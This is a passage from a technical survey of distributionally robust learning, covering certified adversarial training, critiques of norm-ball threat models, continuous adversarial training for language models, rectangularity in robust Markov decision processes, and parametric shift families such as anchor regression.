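At γ = 2, the adversary's objective becomes z² − (z − 1)² = 2z − 1, which has no upper limit. When γ is just above 2, small changes in γ have large effects. Lowering γ from 3 to 2.5 moves the worst point from 3 to 5, and the certified loss at the corresponding radius rises from 9 to 25.

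The bound is loose when the radius does not match γ. With γ = 4 and a radius of 2, the bound is 4 · 2 + 2 = 10, while the true worst case is 9.

For networks, the condition that γ must exceed L can restrict the method to small shifts. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is γ times the distance moved. If the slope of a network's loss never exceeds 1 and L is 10, γ must be greater than 10, so every point moves less than 0.1. In the example, the points could move any distance only because the slope of z² keeps growing.

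### The algorithm and its certificate

Each training step of the method does the following:

1. It draws a training example z₀.
2. It uses gradient ascent from z₀ to find a point z that nearly maximises ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, z₀).
3. It takes an ordinary gradient step on θ, using the loss at z.

When the peak is unique, the gradient of φ with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at the peak, so the last step lowers the intended objective. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in θ, the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T steps. For a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, the average squared gradient of the objective shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a level that depends on how accurately the second step finds the peak. With 15 ascent steps per example, training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

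The proof requires a loss that is smooth in the inputs, which rules out ReLUs because they have a corner at zero. Sinha and colleagues instead use *exponential linear units* (ELUs), which bend gradually. The proof also relies on the Euclidean cost. A penalty on the largest coordinate change (the ∞-norm) does not curve the objective in every direction, so they offer only a heuristic for that case.

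The certificate extends from the training sample to the distribution behind it. With high probability, and for every model and every radius ρ at once,

worst-case expected loss ≤ γρ + average of φ on the training data + sampling error.

The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error may be too large for the bound to be useful where security is critical. A learner can also apply the formula to a test set to bound the loss on perturbed versions of those particular examples, in which case there is no sampling error.

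In the main MNIST experiment, all the methods classified at least 99% of unperturbed test digits correctly, so robust training barely reduced accuracy on them. The new method withstood small attacks better than the gradient heuristics, including attacks in the ∞-norm, which it was not trained to resist. The strong concavity at 98% of the training images is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the check measures curvature only at the training points and cannot rule out sharper curvature nearby.

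Halving the penalty γ to allow larger shifts was enough to make the method a heuristic, and other methods then did better against large attacks. Wang and colleagues object in *MixTrain* that the bound is useful only for very small perturbations, such as those with a 2-norm of at most 0.1. The penalty thus makes the problem tractable mainly when the adversary can make only small changes.

### Whether norm balls describe real changes

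Gilmer and colleagues doubt that defenses against bounded perturbations make deployed systems safer. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes to a randomly chosen input, and found no convincing case. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers tolerate obvious changes. A malware writer can rewrite the entire program, as long as it still works.

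Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers motivate norm balls with an attacker who alters a sign very slightly to mislead a self-driving car. The attacker could more easily cover the sign or knock it over. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car must cope with a missing sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues question whether anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises ordinary signs less well.

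They also object that norms are a poor measure of visible change. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it changes most images a great deal under any of the usual norms. In a pattern of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift would change every colour value by 255, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 limit. Raising the limit enough to include such shifts would also admit images that look nothing like the original.

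Even the usual limit on perturbation size allows some changes after which an image no longer matches its label. The threat model assumes that the label never changes, so a network that correctly recognised the new content would be marked wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of the attacked test images no longer fitted their original label, so human accuracy would level off near 90%. Their projections for larger networks and datasets also level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

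Gilmer and colleagues criticise papers that claim to improve security, but they accept that there may be other reasons to study small perturbations. One is that a norm ball can serve as a minimal test. If the realistic set of changes includes all small perturbations, a model that fails inside the ball must also fail on the larger set. Bartoldson and colleagues reason similarly that the lack of a strong defence for a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 is concerning for much larger models. The ball is also defined precisely enough for a proof, unlike "any picture that still looks like a horse". Sinha and colleagues credit ∞-norm models with laying a foundation for research but think that progress on larger perturbations may require moving beyond them.

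The minimal test matters more when an attacker produces the shift than when the shift comes from an ordinary change, such as a new camera or hospital. An attacker can search thousands of directions for the one that makes the model fail, so a failure inside the ball is a real weakness. Ordinary changes involve no such search, and Brau and colleagues note that small adversarial perturbations rarely occur by chance. For ordinary shifts, failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a model, and passing it is useful mainly if the robustness carries over to other kinds of change.

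### Protection against unforeseen perturbations

A robustness guarantee for one norm gives only a weak guarantee for another. A proof for the ∞-norm ball of radius 8/255 covers every perturbation with a 2-norm of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but the usual 2-norm test on CIFAR-10 allows 0.5. When all 3,072 input values change by the same amount, a proof for a 2-norm of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2.3/255 per value. Any wider protection depends on what the network happens to learn.

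Tests of whether robustness in one norm carries over to others have had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues trained MNIST networks on 2-norm perturbations and found that they also resisted small ∞-norm attacks. But *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench in several norms and reports worst-case failures that testing in a single norm misses. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) observes that most defences still concentrate on the ∞-norm and the 2-norm, and proposes updating a model as new kinds of attack appear.

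Common corruptions such as blur and changes in brightness are closer to everyday distribution shift. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that a standard adversarially trained network classified 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the most severe level of corruption. This figure alone does not show that adversarial training helped, since an ordinary network of the same design might have done as well or better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies how well adversarial training transfers to other inputs. It trains networks on ∞-norm perturbations and tests them on original images, perturbations from three kinds of norm ball, and common corruptions.

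Sinha and colleagues report a more encouraging result outside image recognition. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary perturbed the state that followed each action, then tested it under physics that were not part of the training. With a heavier pole, the robust controller lasted 334 of a possible 400 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinary one. Under stronger gravity, the averages were 398 and 190. But the task is simple, with few variables, and perturbing the state may resemble a change in the physics more closely than pixel noise resembles a new camera.

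### Continuous perturbations in language models

Text does not allow the small changes that a norm ball describes. A language model's input consists of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is nothing halfway between two tokens, so gradient ascent can't move a word slightly towards a higher loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, and evaluating each one requires running the model. Adversarial training would have to repeat some version of this search throughout training, on models that are already expensive to train.

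Defenders often perturb the numbers inside the model. The first layer turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and everything after that is continuous. Defenders can therefore use gradient ascent to find a damaging but bounded perturbation to the embeddings or to the activations of a later layer. They then train the model to respond safely despite the perturbation, usually including ordinary examples to preserve its usefulness.

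This simplification gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the damage that altered text can do. Most points near an embedding correspond to no token, so the adversary can produce inputs that no user could type. Replacing one word with another can also move the embedding well outside the ball, so the adversary misses some real word substitutions. Whether training on such perturbations protects a model against altered text therefore has to be tested empirically.

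Results so far suggest that training language models on perturbed embeddings or activations gives some protection against other kinds of attack and failure. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) trained five language models on perturbed embeddings. The models became considerably more robust to attacks made of real text and remained useful, and finding the perturbations took far less computation than searching over text. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) perturbed internal activations instead, on the reasoning that these are more abstract than inputs, so one perturbation may correspond to many different inputs. In most tests, this protected against new kinds of failure better than perturbing the inputs did.

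Training on continuous perturbations still leaves gaps because they don't match real text. *MixAT*, by Dékány and colleagues (2025), combines them with some adversarial text during training. It counts a defence as having failed on a harmful request if any attack in a varied collection succeeds. MixAT failed on fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences, and training took about as long as with continuous perturbations alone.

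These are all measurements against known attacks, and certificates for such models remain far off. Language models use *attention* layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another. The larger the input values, the more a small change can alter the output, so no single constant limits the layer's sensitivity. Researchers have designed modified attention layers that have such a limit. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose certified radii are comparable to those of image networks without attention.

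## Shifts chosen separately in each state of a decision process

When a doctor adjusts a treatment every month, each decision affects the patient's condition at the next visit. In such problems, a distribution shift is a change in how the situation responds to actions. New patients may recover more slowly than those in the trial, or a robot's wheels may slip more than they did in simulation. The adversary chooses the dynamics in each state, and *rectangularity* is the assumption that it makes these choices independently. This makes the problem tractable, but it also lets the adversary combine changes that could never occur together.

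### Decision processes with uncertain dynamics

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. When the learner takes action a in state s, the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the learner receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

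If the learner knows P, the highest possible return from state s, written V(s), satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = the maximum over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. *Value iteration* solves this equation by starting with any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 66 rounds reduce it by a factor of 1,000. Methods that break a long problem into such one-step equations are known as *dynamic programming*.

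In a *robust* MDP, the transition probabilities may be any member P of an ambiguity set U. The learner solves

maximise over π: [ the minimum over P in U of the return of π under P ].

The learner here maximises rewards instead of minimising losses, so the worst case is the lowest return. In the standard version, the adversary chooses P once, before the process starts.

### Forms of rectangularity

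A set U is *sa-rectangular* if the adversary chooses the transition probabilities separately for each pair of state and action. U then contains every combination of one distribution from each set U(s, a). Each U(s, a) might be a KL ball around an estimate from data. A set is *s-rectangular* if the adversary chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular.

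Suppose a state offers two treatments with nominal success rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and the adversary may lower the two rates by 0.4 in total. An s-rectangular set can express this limit. If the learner always chooses the better treatment, the adversary can reduce its success rate to 0.3. If the learner tosses a fair coin, the nominal rate is 0.6 and the adversary can lower it by at most 0.2, which guarantees 0.4. The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains this one lets the adversary lower each rate by 0.4, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.3.

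Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain the difference between sa-rectangularity and s-rectangularity as a game. Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary sees the learner's action before choosing the probabilities. Under s-rectangularity, it must choose them before seeing the action, so the learner can gain by randomising.

*r-rectangular* sets link different states through r shared factors. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define them by

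P(·|s, a) = u₁(s, a) · w₁ + … + u_r(s, a) · w_r.

The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ, a distribution over next states, from a separate set Wᵢ. The weights u are known and non-negative, and they add up to 1. In a medical model, the factors might describe the course of two underlying conditions, mixed 70 to 30 in one state and 30 to 70 in another. Changing one factor would change the dynamics in both states.

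Other proposed forms include *k-rectangular* sets, which allow some coupling between states, and *(ξ, η)-rectangular* sets, which let both the factors and the weights vary. Ou and Bi describe a more general definition, under which a set is rectangular if taking the worst case stage by stage gives the same result as taking it once for the whole process.

### How independence restores the Bellman equation

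Suppose the learner's policy is fixed and the set is s-rectangular. In each state s, the adversary picks transition probabilities Pₛ from a set U(s), and its reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed. As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, in which picking Pₛ is the action. A policy for the adversary is one choice of Pₛ for each state, and rectangularity ensures that every such combination belongs to U. The worst-case return of π from each state thus satisfies its own Bellman equation:

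V_π(s) = the minimum over Pₛ in U(s) of Σ π(a|s) · P(s′|s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV_π(s′)],

where the sum now runs over actions and next states. To find the best policy, the learner also maximises over the action probabilities in each state:

V(s) = the maximum over π(·|s) of the minimum over Pₛ in U(s) of the same sum, with V in place of V_π.

Value iteration still works because if two guesses for V differ by at most δ, the terms in brackets differ by at most γδ, and taking a minimum or a maximum cannot increase this difference. In each round, the learner solves a small minimax problem in each state instead of searching over the dynamics of the whole process. For divergence balls, the dual reformulation makes these problems easy.

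Under sa-rectangularity, the learner can compute each action's worst case separately and choose the action whose worst case is best. Some optimal policy is then deterministic (it never randomises). For s-rectangular sets, the theorem that an optimal policy needs no memory also requires U to be compact (closed and bounded) and convex.

An example from Grand-Clément's notes shows why convexity matters. In one state, the first action succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. A success earns a reward of 1 on the next step, after which the process returns to the same state. If p can only be 0 or 1 and γ is 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a worst-case return of about 2.4. A policy with memory gets about 4.3, because it can toss a coin once, see whether the action succeeded, and succeed every time after that. But if p can be anything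 from 0 to 1, the adversary chooses ½, and memory no longer helps.

### Shared causes and conservatism

Consider a cyclist who rides to another town on one day and back on another. The wind always blows either from the west or from the east, and p is the unknown probability that it blows from the west. The outward ride is on time in a west wind and the return ride in an east wind. If each ride on time earns 1 and there is no discounting, the expected total is

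p + (1 − p) = 1,

whatever the value of p.

A rectangular adversary chooses the wind separately for each ride. For the return ride, the Bellman equation minimises 1 − p, giving 0 at p = 1. For the outward ride, it minimises p plus the value of the return ride, giving 0 at p = 0. The two minimisations can use different values of p, so the worst-case total falls from 1 to 0.

Replacing the coupled set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it is an outer approximation. The guarantee of 0 is valid but useless, because it allows for a climate in which the wind is always from the east on outward days and from the west on return days. If the cyclist knows that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the rectangular worst case is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A learner who uses the rectangular set would then take a bus that guarantees a total of 0.8, although cycling guarantees 1.

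Whether this is too cautious depends on what causes the delays. If roadworks delay one ride and a ferry timetable delays the other, both rides can be delayed, and a worst case of 0 may be right. But often a shared cause affects many states. In the earlier experiment with a pole on a cart, a heavier pole changes the physics in every position. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of patients whose genetic background and other characteristics affect many transitions.

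Statistical estimates can also couple the states. Wang and Si point out that a joint confidence region places one limit on the errors in the whole table of transition probabilities, so a large error in one entry leaves less room for errors in the others. Suppose there are 100 states, the learner's loss increases by the sum of the errors in each state, and the squares of the errors can add up to at most 1. The worst case is an error of 0.1 in every state, which adds 10 to the loss. The smallest rectangular set containing this region allows an error of 1 in every state, which adds 100.

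Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about volume in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The coupled set fills a share of the rectangular set that shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. In two dimensions, a ball fills 79% of the square around it, but in ten it fills only 0.25% of the cube around it. The difference in cost measures the conservatism better, however, and in the example with 100 states the costs differ by a factor of ten.

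A rectangular set may still be appropriate when the dynamics can change during the process. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes a dynamic formulation in which the adversary can choose again at every step, knowing what has happened before. This formulation has Bellman equations even for coupled sets. But it does not use the fact that the same p applies to both rides, so the adversary could change the wind between them, and the cyclist's guarantee would again be 0.

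### How hard coupled sets are

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that even approximating the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general ambiguity sets. They also showed that the best policy may need both randomness and memory.

Grand-Clément presents a short proof, based on work by Goh and colleagues, that computing the worst case exactly is hard. It starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads between n towns allows a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns home. In the decision process, the towns are the states, the learner has no decisions to make, and each visit home earns 1. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road out of a town. Its choices in different towns are coupled because the probabilities of the roads *into* each town must also add up to 1.

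Under this requirement, the average time between visits home is at most n steps. The adversary does best if the traveller comes home exactly every n steps, which gives a return of 1/(1 − γⁿ) and requires a full tour. With four towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.91 if a tour exists and higher otherwise. Without the coupling, the adversary could send the traveller round any loop that avoids home, and value iteration would quickly find the adversary's best choice.

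Li shows that finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when evaluating a policy is easy. The result holds even if the ambiguity set contains only two *transition kernels* (complete tables of transition probabilities), provided the policy may depend only on the current state and the time. The learner can evaluate a policy in this case by computing its cost under each kernel and taking the higher one.

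The proof for deterministic policies uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Take the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6. At each step, the learner chooses which of the two kernels will count the next number as a cost. The worst-case total is the larger of the two sums, and it can be as low as 9 only if the sums are equal, as with 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. Tossing a coin at every step would make both expected totals half the overall sum, here 9, whether or not an equal division exists. For randomised policies, Li therefore adds a second decision to each step to penalise randomising.

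This hardness depends on the policy having no memory. In the example, the first outcome reveals which kernel applies, so a policy with memory could avoid every later cost. Li excludes such policies because the memory they need can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

A learner might instead use *policy gradients*, which repeatedly adjust the action probabilities in a direction that improves the worst-case return. This is guaranteed to give a good result only if the objective has no local optimum worse than the global one. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that robust MDPs have a property of this kind, called *subgradient dominance*, for every compact ambiguity set. Under this property, a policy can be far from optimal only if some small change would noticeably improve it.

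*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) disproves this claim, which earlier work by Kitamura had also made. The counterexample has three states, two actions and two kernels. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But every small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so a gradient method that starts there and takes small steps stays close to it. Li had already found such local optima with two kernels.

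Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding an approximately optimal policy can be NP-hard when the ambiguity set is a finite list of transition kernels. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, total discounted costs range from 0 to 10, and even finding a policy within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard. A similar result holds with sa-rectangular transitions if the adversary may also choose from a finite list of cost functions. Problems with several robust constraints, such as safety requirements, take this form.

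### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

These hardness results don't rule out a Bellman equation for some coupled set. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that no such set exists if the equation must give the correct worst case for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor, which is a strong but natural requirement. If a compact ambiguity set meets this requirement, its convex hull must be s-rectangular. Grand-Clément's notes extend the result from evaluating a policy to finding the best one.

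The proof uses a discount factor of 0, so only the next reward counts. If the starting state is random, the return is a weighted sum of transition probabilities, with one group of terms for each state. The Bellman equation minimises each group separately. The result is correct only if a single member of the set minimises all the groups at once, a condition called *simultaneous solvability*. If the convex hull lacks some combination of local choices, a plane separates that combination from the hull, and the plane's coefficients give a reward function for which the condition fails. For the cyclist, the outward ride is worst at p = 0 and the return ride at p = 1, so no single p is worst for both.

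A second theorem concerns policies that are optimal for every starting distribution. With at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set guarantees that such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors only if it is s-rectangular. To see how this can fail, suppose that one state pays 1 − p whatever the learner does. Another offers a choice between 0 and a bet worth 2p − 1, where p is again unknown and lies between 0 and 1. A learner who starts in the second state should refuse the bet, since it could lose 1. But if the starting state depends on a coin toss, the bet pays off when the other state pays little. Taking it half the time guarantees

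½ · (1 − p) + ½ · ½ · (2p − 1) = ¼

for every p, while always refusing guarantees 0. The best action in the second state thus depends on how likely the learner was to start elsewhere.

The requirement that the equation work for every reward function is essential. If both of the cyclist's rides needed a west wind, p = 0 would be worst for both, and the rectangular calculation would be correct. An r-rectangular set also satisfies a Bellman equation whenever the reward does not depend on the next state, because reaching a given next state then has the same value wherever the process came from. The worst choice of each factor is therefore the same for every state and action.

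This exception can leave the worst case unchanged. Suppose the two factors in the medical example have recovery rates of at least 0.2 and 0.5, and recovery is always good. The adversary chooses the lowest rate for both, so the recovery rate is 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.29 in one state and 0.41 in the other. An adversary who chose separately in each state would produce the same figures. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that whenever a coupled set satisfies a Bellman equation for the given rewards, some rectangular set gives the same worst case for every policy. A coupled set can therefore reduce conservatism only where dynamic programming fails, and the learner then needs another method.

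### Faster methods for s-rectangular sets

The simplest way to reduce conservatism is to use an s-rectangular set instead of an sa-rectangular one. This used to be slow because each step of value iteration requires solving a minimax problem in every state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives faster algorithms for sets that limit the total change across the actions in a state.

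The treatment example shows how to simplify such a problem. To lower both success rates to θ, the adversary must reduce them by a total of (0.7 − θ) + (0.5 − θ). This equals its budget of 0.4 when θ is 0.4, so the worst-case value is 0.4. In general, one can replace the minimax problem with a few simpler ones by finding the smallest change that lowers each action's value to θ, then adjusting θ until these changes together use up the budget.

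Ho and colleagues solve these simpler problems exactly for two common norms and approximately for two divergences. Their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than a leading commercial solver, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than methods for ordinary MDPs. They keep the full guarantee of the s-rectangular set but do not address coupling between states.

### Methods for coupled sets

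Some coupled sets may allow efficient evaluation. Kumar and colleagues study sets that place one limit on the total change to all the transition probabilities. They write such a set as a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among the states and actions. Within each of these, the worst change shifts probability between next states in the same direction k everywhere, by an amount b that varies with the state and action. The worst-case return is then

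nominal return − γ · the maximum over b and k of (k·v)(d·b) / (1 + γ(k·u)).

Here v is the nominal value of each state, d measures how often the policy visits each state, and u is the value each state would have if b were the reward. The formula averages b over the policy's actions in each state. The adversary gains by moving probability away from valuable next states and by using its budget in states that the policy visits often.

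The formula assumes a radius small enough that no probability becomes negative. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the NP-hardness proof of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem does not apply, because that proof needs sets with many linear constraints. This does not prove that the problem is tractable. Wang and Si credit this line of work with polynomial-time evaluation when the sum of the absolute changes is limited. That result covers only evaluating policies, and Li's example with two kernels shows that finding the best one may still be hard.

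Policy gradients can find the best policy under extra conditions. In the counterexample, the policy would have to change in conflicting ways for different worst-case kernels. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient dominance holds if every policy has only one worst-case kernel. It also holds if, for each policy, one of the worst-case kernels gives the highest cost for every state and action at once. Both sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets meet the second condition.

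If either condition holds and the process can start in any state, the method finds a policy within ε of the best in O(1/ε⁴) updates. Halving the error takes up to 16 times as many updates. The bound also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ when γ is 0.9, so it is of little use for predicting running times in practice.

Neither condition helps much with the sets for which it is most needed. Li proves that if every policy has a unique worst-case kernel in a finite list, that kernel is the same for all policies, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Penalizing the adversary's movement can make the worst case unique even for a coupled set, but this changes the problem the learner solves. Li suggests a way to prove a similar property for s-rectangular sets, while Kitamura and colleagues still list the question as open and conjecture that the answer is yes.

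Wang and Si avoid the Bellman equation by changing the objective to the average reward per step over unlimited time. Because the adversary has committed to one kernel, the learner can gradually discover how it behaves. They measure a policy's *regret*, its total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for the true kernel. If regret grows more slowly than time for every kernel in the set, the average shortfall per step approaches zero and the policy is optimal for the robust problem. For example, a regret of √T after T steps means an average shortfall of 0.01 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million.

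This result does not need rectangularity, but it requires that the learner can keep adapting after deployment, that the dynamics stay fixed, and that no early mistake permanently reduces the achievable average. Early performance can be poor, because the learner must keep trying actions that may turn out badly. To limit these losses, Wang and Si design a policy that follows the best plan for a candidate worst-case kernel and tests whether the observations fit that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the policy switches to learning for the rest of the current period. However long the process runs, the policy's expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the robust average reward times the number of steps.

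## Shifts limited to a parametric family

In the cyclist's problem, one unknown number, the probability p of a west wind, described every climate the adversary could choose. A *parametric family* describes distribution shifts in the same way. Each distribution Q_δ in the family corresponds to a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_k), with δ = 0 for the nominal distribution. The adversary may choose any δ in a bounded set Δ:

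worst case = the maximum over δ in Δ of R(θ, Q_δ).

The family can come from knowledge of how the data arise, or a neural network can learn it. One parameter can affect many parts of the distribution, so changes with a shared cause stay linked. Finding the worst shift can still be hard, even with finitely many parameters. If there is only one, the learner can try 100 values and pick the one with the highest expected loss. A grid this fine over 31 parameters has 10⁶² points, and the expected loss may have many local maxima. A tractable method therefore needs a further assumption about how the loss depends on δ.

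### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) derives the family of shifts from differences already visible in the training data. An *anchor* is a variable that records a source of these differences, such as the hospital, region or date, and that no other variable in the model influences. The method assumes that linear equations relate the anchor, the inputs, the label and any hidden variables. It also assumes that future shifts move the data in the same directions as the anchor did, though perhaps farther.

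Their main example has an input X, a label Y, a hidden variable H, and an anchor A that is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. As a medical illustration, X could be blood pressure, Y heart damage, A the effect of diet in one of two regions, and H an unrecorded genetic predisposition. The learner predicts Y by bX. If a new diet adds v to everyone's blood pressure in place of A, the expected squared error is

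(1 − b)²v² + (1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1.

The shift appears only in the first term, and v² equals 1 in the training data. Allowing v² to rise to γ therefore multiplies that term by γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same for any number of variables:

worst case = mean square of the errors that the anchor does not explain + γ · mean square of the errors that it does.

When the anchor is a region, the part of each error that it explains is the average error in that region. At γ = 1 the formula is ordinary least squares, and a larger γ penalises models whose average error differs between regions. To solve the robust problem, the learner multiplies by √γ the part of each variable that the anchor explains, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. In the example, this gives the following errors.

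| γ | b | Training data | v² = 5 | v² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| No limit | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The last row uses the true causal effect of blood pressure on heart damage. Its error doesn't change with diet, but it doesn't use the information in blood pressure about genetic predisposition, so its error is higher than the third row's until v² reaches 12.

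The guarantee holds only for shifts in the directions the anchor moved the data. Suppose diet has no effect in the new population, but the average predisposition is higher by 2. The error at γ = 5 is then 15.8, compared with 10.3 for ordinary least squares, so protecting the model against one shift has made it more vulnerable to another. If the anchor had also affected H or Y in the training data, the family would have included some shifts of this kind, along with some Y|X shifts.

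The learner must record the anchor for every training example, though not for future ones, and must choose γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend cross-validation that holds out whole anchor levels, such as entire days. This assumes that future differences resemble past ones. Using 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, they predicted demand from the weather, with the date as the anchor. The 90th percentile of daily error was lowest when γ was about 2, where it was 10% lower than with ordinary least squares. They chose this γ by its performance on the held-out data, which may overstate the gain.

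### Shifts in known mechanisms

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) does not assume a linear model, but it only evaluates a predictor that has already been trained. The user specifies which mechanisms may change, and everything else stays fixed.

Their running example is a model that predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors test sick patients more often, so an order is a clue that the patient is sick, but its meaning changes if the hospital adopts a new testing policy. The user describes such changes by adding δ to the *log-odds* of a test, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a test. Setting δ to 1 raises a probability of 27% to 50% and a probability of 73% to 88%. Using a separate δ for healthy and sick patients lets their testing rates change differently.

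Without a limit on δ, the worst policy tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. An adversary who may choose any fifth of the patients within each health status can produce the same absurd policy. With a parametric family, the user can set the limit in familiar terms, for instance by finding the δ that lowers the overall testing rate from 20% to 15%.

Each shift in the family reweights the training distribution, so one could estimate its expected loss from weighted examples. But the estimate becomes erratic when a few examples have large weights, and finding the worst δ this way is generally NP-hard. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function around the training distribution:

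expected loss ≈ training loss + g·δ + ½ δ·Hδ,

where g contains the slopes of the expected loss at δ = 0 and H is now the matrix of its second derivatives. Both are averages that the user can estimate from training data. For a single change in the log-odds of a test, g measures how the loss varies with testing among otherwise similar patients.

Suppose 20% of patients have a test, and the model's average loss is 1.0 for them and 0.5 for the rest. At δ = 0, the overall loss is 0.6, its slope is 0.08 and its second derivative is 0.048. At δ = 1, the second-order approximation gives 0.704, and the exact loss is 0.702. At δ = 3, the approximation gives 1.056, but the exact loss is 0.917 and no testing policy could raise it above 1.0.

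The quadratic need not be concave, but its maximum within a ball ‖δ‖ ≤ λ is still tractable. The dual problem has one unknown, the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, and gives the exact maximum. This works for any single quadratic constraint, so the user can allow larger shifts in some parameters than in others. The method does not extend to a separate limit on each parameter, because maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general.

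The tractable problem only approximates the real one, and its answer may be above or below the true worst case. Thams and colleagues bound the error by ‖δ‖² times a term that depends on how much the second derivatives change between the training distribution and the shifted one. The approximation is exact for a linear model with normally distributed variables, the setting of anchor regression.

A check of the method against known shifts used synthetic faces, generated from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a classifier that predicted gender. The family had 31 parameters, with λ = 2. Across 100 validation samples, the shifts that the quadratic method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, close to the 86.3% it predicted. A direct search with weighted examples predicted 82.1%, but the shifts it found lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, because the search favored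 shifts whose effect it overestimated. It also took about 200 times as long.

The user must know which mechanisms may change and which variables they depend on, and must have data on those variables. The user doesn't need to model the images themselves, but the method cannot cover a change in how faces with given attributes look, such as one caused by a new camera. Thams and colleagues warn that the result can be falsely reassuring if the chosen shifts omit an important real one.

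### A generative model as the adversary

Often nobody knows which mechanisms will change. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, let a neural network represent the shifts. Their adversary is a language model that assigns a probability q(x, y) to every text x with label y, and its parameters ψ define the family. The aim is to solve

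minimise over θ: [ the maximum over ψ of the expected loss under q ],

where the KL divergence of q from the training distribution p may not exceed κ. They could not solve this directly, and made five approximations.

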